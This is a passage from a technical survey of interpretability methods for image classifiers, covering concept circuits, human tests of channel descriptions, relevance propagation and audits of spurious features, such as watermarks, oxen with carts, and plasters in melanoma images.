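This goes further than the handwritten descriptions in Granular Concept Circuits, but Cao and colleagues don't measure how accurate the captions are. The weights determine which groups GPT-4o is given, but it explains how one forms from another only by comparing pictures. If fins appear in both groups, GPT-4o can write that the earlier fins become part of the later shark, although the earlier group might contribute through the water around them. One could test this by giving GPT-4o earlier groups with very low weights. If it reported just as many matches, its accounts would be weak evidence of how the network works. Because GPT-4o is allowed to ignore outliers, it is also more likely to miss a second concept that has only a few patches.

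Cao and colleagues also use the groups to look for misleading associations. Their measure of how strongly an image patch $v$ activates a group $G$ is a geometric mean,

$$M(v, G) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G} \log \frac{|a_s(v)|}{\max a_s}\right),$$

where $a_s(v)$ is channel $s$'s activation for the patch and $\max a_s$ its highest activation in the dataset. Two channels at 0.9 of their maximum give 0.9, but one at 0.9 and one at 0.01 give only about 0.09. That suits mixed channels, since a petal channel that also responds to something else counts only if the other petal channels respond too. A single unsuitable channel could ruin the measure, however, so in practice they use only the five channels closest to the group's centre.

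For the class "bee" in ResNet-50, Cao and colleagues found three groups of channels in the last block, for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most images wrongly classified as bees strongly activated the petal and background groups. When the researchers switched off these groups, the network no longer predicted "bee", while switching off random channels hardly changed the prediction. Kim and colleagues had earlier suspected that petals contributed to these errors, because the word occurred often in captions of such images. Switching off the groups adds evidence that the network uses petals to predict "bee". To check the groups' names, Cao and colleagues looked for the images whose bee score fell most when each group was off, and these did contain petals, greenery or bees.

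### How the settings change the number of circuits

The 17 circuits for the scoreboard may represent fewer than 17 concepts, because each circuit starts from one root channel, and two roots that both respond to sky would produce two circuits for the same concept. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several circuits, especially with strict thresholds. Relaxing the rule for roots from the top 1 per cent to the top 10 per cent yields more circuits, but some are less relevant to the image.

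The number of possible roots also depends on the network's width. The 16 blocks of ResNet-50 have 15,104 output channels in total. Each channel has 1 per cent of the images in its top 1 per cent, so an average image should be in the top 1 per cent for about 151 channels. Finding only 17 or 11 circuits means that these images had unusually few roots, or that many roots produced no circuit or were not counted separately. A wider network would have more possible roots even if the image contained no more concepts.

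The ablation test doesn't help much in choosing the thresholds. Kwon and colleagues tried starting percentiles from 60 to 95 for the sensitivity threshold. Lower percentiles added more channels to the circuits, but removing the circuits had a broadly similar effect. At 95, the class score in ResNet-50 fell from 17.17 to 6.41, and at 90 it fell from 16.77 to 6.60. They recommend values between 90 and 95 mainly because lower ones add redundant circuits and take longer to compute. The test can therefore identify important channels, but it can't determine the boundaries between circuits.

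A polysemantic channel makes these boundaries even less certain. Suppose half of a root channel's top images show digital clocks and the other half show cauliflowers. A later channel for clocks and one for cauliflowers can each share half of those images, so both can pass the semantic test. If a photograph shows only a clock, the cauliflower channel is probably already inactive, so muting the root cannot lower its activation further. But if a photograph shows both, muting the root may lower the activation of both later channels, and the search then joins clocks and cauliflowers in one circuit.

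Conversely, the semantic test can reject a genuine link when the later channel is the mixed one. In the table above, the cauliflower channel might also respond to clocks, but slightly less strongly. Its top images would then show almost only cauliflowers, and the test would reject the link from the clock channel. Kwon and colleagues warn that a strict semantic threshold can remove valid connections of polysemantic channels, so they chose the average as the cut-off. But a more lenient threshold makes it easier to join unrelated concepts.

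NeurFlow has other limits. It always divides a channel's top patches into at least two clusters, although a later step can merge them again if their activations are similar enough. It also takes all patches from images that the network assigns to one class. In the circuit for "digital clock", the clock-and-cauliflower channel would therefore produce only clock patches, and the circuit would miss the channel's second use. The number of groups reflects only the concepts found within a class, not all the concepts that its channels encode.

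A circuit made of connections instead of whole channels could avoid some of these problems, since a mixed channel can use different incoming and outgoing connections for each concept. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) make this argument for vision transformers. Their method tests connections by removing them one at a time, and keeps those whose loss would harm the prediction. Hamblin and colleagues had already separated the terrier and cylinder circuits of a convolutional network by selecting kernels, but someone first had to sort the pictures into terriers and cylinders.

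### Circuits that survive changes in the images

A circuit also depends on the images used to find it. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) extend existing methods with a procedure that keeps only the parts of a circuit that do not depend on a few particular images. Their circuits cover whole classes, not single concepts. For each class, they take 50 images and run the original method 1,000 times, each time on a random subset made by deleting each image with probability $p = 0.6$. A channel enters the certified circuit if the method chooses it in more than 95 per cent of the runs, allowing for sampling error. The procedure rules out channels that the method almost never chooses and leaves the rest undecided, which also keeps them out of the circuit.

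The guarantee follows from the random deletions. Suppose a channel is chosen in 95 per cent of the runs and someone replaces one image. In 60 per cent of the runs, that image is deleted anyway, so replacing it can make a difference in at most 40 per cent. The channel would still be chosen in at least 55 per cent, a majority. With $r$ changes, all of them are deleted with probability $p^r$. For a channel chosen with frequency $\tau$, the majority is safe as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge 0.5$, which gives

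$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

For $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced image with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The proof is somewhat weaker than the paper's claim that the certified circuit would remain unchanged. After one replacement, a channel's frequency could fall from 95 to 55 per cent. The channel would still win a majority vote but no longer meet the 95 per cent rule, so repeating the whole procedure with the new images could leave it out.

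In practice, the circuits were quite stable across forty runs with different random deletions, with an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.973. These runs used the same images, so they test only the effect of the procedure's randomness. When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again in other image collections, the certified circuits usually overlapped more than the ordinary ones, except in ImageNet-O, where both varied widely.

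Protecting against more changes requires more images. With a deletion probability of 0.99, the formula allows 59 changes, but only half an image out of 50 would remain on average. With 1,000 images per class, the method still produced better circuits than the original method at this setting.

Anani and colleagues then switched off all channels outside each circuit in ResNet-101 and measured how often the network predicted the circuit's class. The circuits came from ImageNet. The table gives the results at the size that worked best for each collection.

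| Test images | Full network, accuracy in % | Ordinary circuit, accuracy in % | Certified circuit, accuracy in % | Channels kept, ordinary, in % | Channels kept, certified, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 | 70 | 34 |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings and poses | 20 | 73 | 93 | 40 | 27 |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that mislead classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 | 40 | 34 |
| ImageNet-C: blurred images | 57 | 72 | 92 | 70 | 42 |
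| ImageNet-O: objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81 | 93 | 98 | 70 | 42 |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate in every row. Keeping channels chosen in more than half of the runs worked less well, so the strict threshold helps more than averaging alone. On a vision transformer, however, accuracy improved by at most about two percentage points.

Anani and colleagues interpret the higher accuracy as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept and generalise better. But each circuit is tested only on images assigned to its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. This is a serious concern because the certified circuits give the expected class label 98 per cent of the time on ImageNet-O, where no picture shows an object from the network's classes. One would also need to test each circuit on images of other classes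 and count how often it wrongly predicts its own.

A circuit can be more accurate than the full network without being faithful to it. On ImageNet-A, the full network is right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so in most cases the circuits do not reproduce the network's answer. For the class "digital watch", channels in the certified circuit respond to watch faces and dials, while many that the procedure leaves undecided respond to hands and wrists. Leaving out the undecided channels may produce a better watch detector, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation of its decisions should include the channels that respond to them.

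The certified circuits are also large. On ImageNet they keep about a third of 3,840 candidate channels, or nearly 1,300 per class, which is far too many for a person to read. One could apply the same random deletions to the dataset that supplies the top images for Granular Concept Circuits. Links that depend on one or two shared images would then often disappear.

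## Human tests of the scores and descriptions

Automatic tests of scores and names depend on a second model, for example using CLIP to determine whether two patches are alike. Researchers have also put such questions to people, usually paid workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. In some studies people give an opinion, such as how many themes a set of patches has. In others they predict how a channel will respond, and researchers check the predictions against the network's activations.

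### Counting the themes in a set of patches

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people to test the SemanticLens scores for clarity and polysemanticity. They also tested a third score, which measures the similarity of two channels as the cosine between their average embeddings. All the patches came from the last layer before the classifier in several ResNets.

| Question | What participants saw | Chance, in % | Sets of answers kept |
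|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three groups is the odd one out? | Two groups from one channel and one from another, ten patches each | 33 | 59 of 108 |
| Which of two groups is clearer? | Ten patches from each of two channels | 50 | 74 of 90 |
| How many themes are there? | Twenty patches from one channel | 25 | 85 of 108 |

In the last task, participants could answer "one", "two" or "three or more", or say that the images had no common theme. Dreyer and colleagues counted "one" as 0, "two" and "three or more" as 1, and no common theme as 0.5. They compared these values with the polysemanticity score. Participants also rated the clarity of single groups on a five-point scale.

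The scores correlated strongly with people's judgements, at above 0.74, though a correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45 per cent of the variation in the judgements unexplained. The correlations cover only participants who passed the checks, and almost half failed them in the odd-one-out task. The checks for the polysemanticity task used patches from one clear channel or a mixture from two. The clarity score had selected these channels, so people who disagreed with that score were more likely to be excluded.

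The increase in clarity after clustering probably matched people's answers less well than the polysemanticity score because it depends on how tight each group is as well as how far apart the groups are. Suppose two channels each have 20 patches in two groups of ten. In the first channel, the average similarity is 0.3 within a group and 0 between groups. In the second, the values are 0.9 and 0.6. Clarity increases by 0.16 in both, but the polysemanticity score, which compares the directions of the clusters, is 1 for the first channel and 0.34 for the second. People would probably see two themes in the first channel, and one theme or two closely related ones in the second.

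The study counts "two" and "three or more" concepts the same, so it can't show whether the score rises with the number of concepts. Participants also saw only the strongest responses, so they would probably have missed the dogs in channel 136, as the score would.

### Rating names and writing captions

Bai and colleagues asked workers to rate the names that four methods gave to 800 channels in ResNet-50 and 200 in a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. Three workers judged each channel. They saw ten images that strongly activated the channel and rated, from 1 to 5, whether each name accurately described most of the images. They also picked the best of the four names. Random guessing would pick each method 25 per cent of the time.

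| Method | ResNet-50: average rating | ResNet-50: chosen as best, in % | ResNet-18: average rating | ResNet-18: chosen as best, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13 | 3.33 | 13 |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13 | 3.14 | 13 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23 | 3.52 | 19 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51 | 4.14 | 55 |

The analysis includes only the responses, about 73 per cent, in which the name the worker chose as best was also among those they rated highest. Describe-and-Dissect has a large lead in both networks. CLIP-Dissect's names had been closer to the right answer on the class units of ResNet-50, but a single word is often enough for those units, while channels in hidden layers more often need a phrase.

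The comparison favours Describe-and-Dissect in one respect, because workers saw the images it selected. It ranks images by a channel's average activation, whereas MILAN ranks them by peak activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of images would be fair to every method. The study also had no random names as a control. Even the lowest average rating was above 3, the neutral point of the scale, and a meaningless name might have scored only slightly lower.

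For mixed channels, the wording of the question is a bigger problem. If seven of the ten images show clocks and three show cauliflowers, "digital clock" accurately describes most of them and deserves a high rating. The raters also did not see how the channel responded to anything else. In a smaller test, Bai and colleagues removed the step that checks the proposed names with generated pictures, and the average rating fell only from 3.97 to 3.84. That step may matter more than this small drop indicates, since a name can fit all ten images without identifying what activates the channel.

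People can also write the descriptions themselves. For MILAN's training data in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, three workers described each unit. They were told that the highlighted regions might show one thing or several. For one unit in the last stage of a ResNet-152, one worker wrote "chains, poles and animals", another "long, thin objects" and the third "brown snakes". The first answer suggests three concepts, the second suggests one abstract property, and the third covers only some of the images.

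The researchers used BERTScore to measure the agreement between descriptions. BERTScore compares the words of two texts using a language model's embeddings and gives identical texts a score of 1. For each network below, MILAN was trained only on descriptions of other networks.

| Network and training images | MILAN with people | Network Dissection with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
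| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MILAN's captions agree with human descriptions more than those descriptions agree with each other, but this doesn't mean MILAN describes channels better than people do. If three human descriptions scatter around a common centre, a description at the centre is closer to each of them than they are to one another. MILAN's captions are indeed more uniform than human ones, averaging 2.7 words instead of about 4.5 and using about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. The same effect would explain why the constant label "depictions" did so well on this dataset, and it fits the low ratings that workers gave MILAN's names when they could compare them with others.

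Barez and colleagues suggest using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure agreement between people. People would have to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as the number of themes, but the results would show more directly whether they agree that a channel is mixed.

### Predicting what activates a channel

A more demanding test is whether example images help people predict a channel's responses. In an early laboratory study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Judy Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two photographs would activate a channel more. Seeing other photographs that strongly activated the channel helped them more than seeing feature visualizations, which are synthetic images optimized to activate it.

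Synthetic pictures might still be better at showing causes. Photographs of dogs' eyes usually show dogs' faces too, so viewers can't easily tell which of the two activates a channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using channels from InceptionV1 and 323 workers. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

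Guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers. Participants reached 60 per cent without reference images, perhaps because covering the main object often matters more than covering the background. They reached about 67 per cent with nine synthetic pictures, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, whether alone or combined with synthetic pictures. Blurring everything in the reference photographs except the most important patch did not noticeably improve the results. The two lead researchers also took the test as experts, and the kind of reference image made little difference to their results.

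Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as the probability that a person predicts the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the probability without it. By this formula, synthetic pictures had a utility of about 7 percentage points and photographs 6 or 7. The 67 per cent alone would make them look much more useful. Barez and colleagues propose a similar difference for how often people fix a model's errors, which neither ratings nor prediction tasks measure.

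### Larger networks and harder questions

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the approach to nine networks, including two vision transformers. More than 1,900 workers took part, and thirty of them judged each of the 767 units. They saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Chance accuracy was again 50 per cent.

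With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers were somewhat harder to interpret. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs in every network tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that larger networks, or networks trained on more data, were easier to interpret. They had thought larger networks might be, because a larger network has more room to give each feature its own unit.

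However, accuracy on this task hardly depends on whether a unit is mixed. Suppose a channel responds equally to clocks and cauliflowers, and the nine strong references include some of each. Participants can then match the new photograph to a reference whether it shows a clock or a cauliflower. A weaker second concept also has little effect. If it accounts for one in ten of the strongest images, there is a $0.9^9$, or 39 per cent, chance that none of nine random references shows it. The new photograph shows this concept one time in ten, and participants who have to guess are still right half the time, so the expected loss of accuracy is about 2 percentage points. Networks with very different numbers of polysemantic channels could therefore all reach 80 per cent.

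For the same reason, these results do not contradict the SemanticLens finding that wider ResNets have fewer polysemantic channels. They also can't show whether Gupta and Kumar were right that deeper channels mix more concepts. In most of the networks, how well people did depended little on a layer's position, but in the two trained on 400 million captioned images, later layers were clearly easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between a unit's score and how sparsely it was active. A sparsity penalty had made channels clearer in the SemanticLens experiments, but those compared networks trained differently, not units within the same networks.

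The high accuracy also depended on the choice of new photographs. The first test used the images that activated a unit most and least in the entire dataset. For ResNet-50 and a ResNet trained the same way as CLIP, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthetic pictures. Units that were easy in the first test were not necessarily easy in the later ones.

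They take this as evidence that people understand little of a unit's overall behaviour. They considered whether the less extreme photographs might reflect a different kind of response, but argued against this because the activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly. However, the concept could still change within a smooth distribution. In channel 136, for example, snow could gradually give way to dogs without a second peak. We should also expect part of the drop even for a channel with one concept, because a perfect detector for one class would still respond to near misses at the 99th percentile.

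### Automated judges checked against people

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. They released their data, including about 76,000 responses that passed the quality checks, so that others could develop automatic substitutes for human tests.

One substitute, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), replaces the participant with a measure of image similarity. For a new photograph $x$ and the nine strongest reference images $x_1, \dots, x_9$ of a unit $u$, the similarity is

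$$\mathrm{sim}(x, u) = \max_{k=1,\dots,9} \mathrm{sim}(x, x_k).$$

This artificial participant uses only the closest reference, so it can match a clock to a clock no matter how many of the other references show cauliflowers. A mixed channel can therefore score as well as a pure one, as it can with people. The researchers needed a substitute for human participants partly because they wanted to score directions that combine several channels, and the human data covered only individual units.

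*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which predicts how well people would do on a unit and correlates well with the human results. According to the online figures for an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the human ranking of the networks from the 2023 study. In that version, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

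Embedding models did better than people in the SemanticLens odd-one-out test. Participants found the group from the other channel in 85.6 per cent of cases, and the embeddings did so in more than 97 per cent. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that automatic measures may sometimes be more reliable than people, but point out that workers on the platform often hurry. The test also doesn't measure whether a channel mixes concepts. The two groups from one channel were alternate images from its top 20, so if the channel responded to clocks and cauliflowers, each group would probably contain both.

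The experiments of 2020 to 2023 measured how much people understood about a unit, whereas in the newer SemanticLens study and Pach and colleagues' comparison of image sets, people mainly checked an automatic score that the researchers then applied to many more units. This makes large comparisons possible, but each check covers only the conditions in which it was done. For instance, Pach and colleagues' score agreed with people hardly more often than chance when two units had similar scores. For channel similarity, newer versions of CLIP matched people's judgements better than older ones, so a check on one version may not apply to another. It applies even less to the vision-language models that judged DUNE's subunits, because those answer a written question instead of measuring a distance. For language models, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in evaluation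 data that can inflate automatic scores.

Good agreement with people also doesn't show whether the network treats two patches alike. In channel 271, people would probably separate the dog ears from the toy windmills, as CLIP does, even if the channel detects the triangular shape they share. Using both CLIP and people as judges would not reveal this mistake, because both judge only what the pictures look like. A prediction task could reveal it, for example by asking people to predict which would activate the channel more, a plain triangle or a dog with its ears hidden.

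## Explaining and auditing a model's decisions with described parts

Explaining a decision requires knowing what a channel responds to, how much it contributes to the class score, and which part of the image produced that contribution. Knowing what the channel responds to is not enough, because an image can activate a channel that has no effect on the predicted class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that computes both the channel's contribution and the part of the image that produced it.

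### From the class score back to the pixels

Concept Relevance Propagation applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the class score, which it treats as an amount of relevance. Suppose lower channel $i$ adds $z_{ij}$ (its activity times the weight) to the input of channel $j$, and all such additions sum to $z_j$. If channel $j$ has relevance $R_j$, channel $i$ receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}.$$

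The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what the biases absorb. Propagating it straight to the pixels produces a single heatmap that mixes the effects of all channels. To separate them, Achtibat and colleagues stop at a chosen layer, set the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continue down to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows only that channel's effect, and its values add up to the channel's share of the class score. Adding up the values in one region gives the part of that share that comes from the region.

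In an invented example, a network gives a photograph a score of 10 for "digital clock". Three channels in the last layer produce this score.

| Label of the channel | Activation | Weight for "digital clock" | Relevance | Share of the score, in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock display | 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 60 |
| Rectangular casing | 5 | 0.60 | 3 | 30 |
| Wooden surface | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 |

A clock display contributed 60 per cent of the score, a rectangular casing 30 per cent and a wooden surface 10 per cent. To locate the display, one keeps the first channel's relevance of 6 and discards the rest. That channel's activation of 8 came from two channels below it, 6 from one for glowing digits and 2 from one for rounded outlines. The digit channel therefore receives 6 × 6/8 = 4.5 of the relevance and the outline channel 1.5. If the relevance that reaches the display's pixels adds up to 5.4, then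 90 per cent of the first channel's relevance comes from the display.

Achtibat and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the head, but such heatmaps nearly always highlight a bird's head or upper body. The separate heatmaps showed that the most relevant channels responded to dots on the plumage, while others responded to a red spot and to black eyes. The researchers chose these names themselves after looking at example images.

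The same calculation can trace how one channel depends on others. In a VGG-16, a channel for animals on branches contributed to the class "bee eater". For one photograph, lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers were among those that contributed to that channel. The result is a concept circuit for a single decision, with a percentage on each link.

### A correct share with the wrong name

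Suppose that the first channel in the table is the dog-and-clock channel from the earlier example, which takes its input from channels for fur, glowing digits and rounded outlines. Most of its top-activating patches show dogs, so an automatic method has labelled it "dog". Its relevance of 6 is still correct, but the explanation attributes 60 per cent of the score for "digital clock" to a dog. The heatmap would help a careful reader notice the error, because it highlights the clock's display.

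The contribution vectors that *PURE* uses to split channels can correct the sentence. This photograph's vector is (0, 6, 2), and the channel's two clusters are centred at (8, 0, 2) for dogs and (0, 9, 2) for clocks. The vector is at a distance of 10 from the dog centre and 3 from the clock centre, so the photograph belongs to the clock cluster. With a separate label for each cluster, the explanation again attributes 60 per cent of the score to a clock display.

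This repair can fail if both concepts are in the picture. If a dog lies next to a clock and both excite the channel equally, the average contribution vector is (4, 4.5, 2), which is equally far from both centres. The method would then have to assign each position in the activation map to a centre separately. There is also always a nearest centre, so an unfamiliar third concept would get one of the two names unless the method rejects vectors that are too far from both.

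Achtibat and colleagues offer another way to get a suitable description, although they did not design it for mixed channels. Their Relevance Maximization selects the images for which a channel is most relevant to a given class, rather than those that activate it most. The dog-and-clock channel would have one set of examples for "digital clock" and a different set for each breed of dog. This works well when the network is right, but if it misclassifies a dog as a digital clock, the examples for "digital clock" would mostly show clocks, even though a dog caused the response. The contribution vector is more useful for explaining such errors because it would still indicate the dog.

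### Buttons and watermarks

An active channel can support a model's decision, count against it, or have no effect on it. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels in a VGG-16 that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, all four were active in similar places. Two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and channel 446 had none. For "laptop computer", the signs were roughly reversed. Channel 446 mattered for "typewriter keyboard". An explanation that listed active channels would have included channel 446 for the remote control, accurately labelled, even though it had no bearing on the decision.

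A channel can be highly relevant to a decision without being decisive. The network recognised a photograph of a safe partly by a watermark across the image. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. These channels had helped the network, but it could still recognise the safe without them.

One of these channels, number 361, was also relevant for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, whose photographs often have similar watermarks. For pumas it responded to whiskers, and for spider's webs to threads. One could call this a single concept, thin white strokes, or two concepts, writing and fine natural lines. When correcting the network, it matters more that the channel is misleading for some classes and useful for others. Achtibat and colleagues warn that deleting it could harm predictions for the classes where it is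 useful, and suggest corrections for individual classes.

They also tested whether such explanations help people find a misleading cue. They trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. For each of five explanation methods, 25 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had to decide whether the border had influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered, in % | Correct when it did not, in % |
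|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM (the best of the ordinary heatmaps) | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients (the worst) | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in both columns. Participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77 per cent, but did little better than chance. Those who saw the new method rated its explanations the least clear, yet made the best decisions. Clarity ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a task with a right answer. However, the participants knew which cue to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. The explanations also used example images instead of text, so the study does not test whether a short label would have worked as well.

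### Faces and misleading words

Checking an entire network by explaining one decision at a time would take too long. If the channels have descriptions, an auditor can search those instead. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced MILAN, was an early attempt to do this.

Researchers used MILAN to find out whether blurring the faces in ImageNet prevents networks from learning to detect faces. They searched its descriptions of 12 networks trained on blurred images, and of networks trained on ordinary ones, for the words "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth". After checking the results by eye, they counted 213 face channels in the ordinary networks and 142 in the networks trained on blurred images, a third fewer. Some of those 142 channels seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces.

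The count shows that blurring does not remove such channels, but it is probably too low, because MILAN can miss one of a channel's concepts, as it did with the cupcakes. The search also could not show whether the networks used these channels to classify anything.

A second experiment did test whether the network used the features that MILAN described. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the word was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without added words. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 channels examined. Deleting only 13 of these channels raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the loss.

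As a control, the researchers selected channels in the same way but ignored their descriptions, and accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore helped identify harmful channels. The 4.9-point gain is slightly inflated because the researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting channels. When they made that decision without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. The role of the other 287 text channels is unclear. They might carry the rest of the misleading signal, respond to text without affecting the decision, or also have useful functions.

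The MILAN paper also reports removing channels from another ResNet-18 in an order based on the wording of their descriptions. Removing channels whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than removing random channels. Removing those described with very dissimilar words, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced it more slowly. These mixed channels may matter less to the network, but the position of the channels could also explain part of the difference. Descriptions with adjectives were most common in early layers, where a deletion disturbs every later layer, while those with dissimilar words were most common in late layers.

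Hernandez and colleagues describe MILAN's output as partial and potentially noisy, and recommend using it to supplement careful expert review, not replace it.

### What a ResNet-50 uses to recognise an ox

SemanticLens combines the two approaches, using labels to sort channels and Concept Relevance Propagation to measure how much the model uses them. An audit begins with a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. For the ImageNet class "ox", the valid concepts include curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. The spurious concepts are things that often appear alongside oxen in photographs, such as carts and palm trees. Dreyer and colleagues compare each channel with every valid concept, using the same score as for naming (similarity to the phrase minus similarity to an empty prompt). The highest result is the channel's valid score.

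The spurious score uses the other list in the same way. A channel with low scores on both lists encodes something unexpected, and a person has to inspect it. Its relevance shows how much the channel matters for the class.

As with naming, averaging the patches is a problem for mixed channels, because it can lower their scores. Suppose half of a channel's patches show horns and half show palm trees. The phrase "curved horns" has a similarity of 0.30 to the first half and 0.16 to the second, and the empty prompt has a similarity of 0.20 to both. The valid score is then about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for a pure horn channel, and the spurious score for palm trees could be just as low. Dreyer and colleagues found lower alignment in a VGG-16 than in wider and more accurate networks, and attribute this partly to its polysemantic channels. Scoring each cluster of patches separately would avoid the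 problem.

In a ResNet-50 trained for longer than the original, the audit found relevant channels for horns and short fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people, because many of the photographs show farmers at work. The channels for palm trees, Indian people and watermarks at first matched none of the available labels, and the researchers identified them by eye before adding these concepts to the spurious list. The paper describes channel 179 as responding to long-furred animals on grass in one place and to Indian people in another. This may be a misprint, but a polysemantic channel could also fit both descriptions.

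Dreyer and colleagues then tested the result with pictures from an image generator that were meant to contain the spurious concepts without an ox. Real photographs of an ox scored higher for "ox" than the generated pictures in over 98 per cent of comparisons when the pictures were of a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person alone. This fell to 91 per cent for pictures of all three together, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely classes for more than half of these pictures.

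The audit also correctly predicted a difference between the ResNet-50 and the VGG-16, which makes the result more convincing. According to the audit, both networks used carts, but only the ResNet-50 used palm trees. When the generated pictures showed palm trees instead of savanna, the ResNet-50 responded much more strongly than the VGG-16. However, an image generator asked for a person pulling a cart under palm trees could add an ox that wasn't requested, so the pictures need checking.

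The alignment audit also covered 26 further classes, with about 15 valid concepts each. In every class, some relevant channels matched spurious or background concepts, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and Black people for "steel drum". The method makes such matches likely. It ranks channels by their highest relevance on any test image of the class, so one photograph of a child with a screwdriver can be enough to rank a child channel highly. Which concepts count as spurious also depends on who writes the lists. The valid concepts for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", although grassland counts as spurious for "ox". The audit is therefore better evidence that these networks use context than that the context does harm in each of the 26 classes.

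### Skin cancer and the ABCDE rule

Medicine has written rules for some decisions, so researchers can take the list of valid concepts from those rules instead of their own ideas. Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule, which stands for asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving. Dreyer and colleagues translated the rule into phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and used them to audit a VGG-16 that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. A single photograph cannot show a lesion evolving, so they used signs such as bleeding and crusts instead. They took the embeddings from a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

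The network had learned several of these concepts, but it had also learned to treat reddened skin and blue plasters as evidence against melanoma, and measuring scales as slight evidence for it. This is dangerous because a melanoma can have a plaster next to it. No melanoma in the test images appeared with a plaster or reddened skin, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the error.

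Dreyer and colleagues tried two corrections. They deleted the 40 channels, out of 512 in the last layer before the classifier, whose labels referred to artefacts. Separately, they retrained the network after removing the training images with artefacts and pasting artefacts onto other images at random. Both corrections improved accuracy on clean images, for melanoma from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. They then added plasters, rulers or a red tint to clean test images. Retraining substantially reduced the network's sensitivity to these artefacts, but deleting the channels left it almost as sensitive as before. With the red tint, the accuracy of the network without the 40 channels dropped by more than 20 per cent on images without melanoma.

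So even if all 40 labels were right, artefacts also influenced the decision through channels other than the labelled ones. These channels may have responded to plasters or redness more weakly, or as a second concept that their labels left out. For the red tint, the researchers coloured the whole image, including the lesion. Colour is a valid sign of melanoma, so a channel that correctly responds to lesion colour would also respond to the tint. Undetected spurious channels therefore don't account for all of the remaining drop.

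### Artefacts that single channels miss

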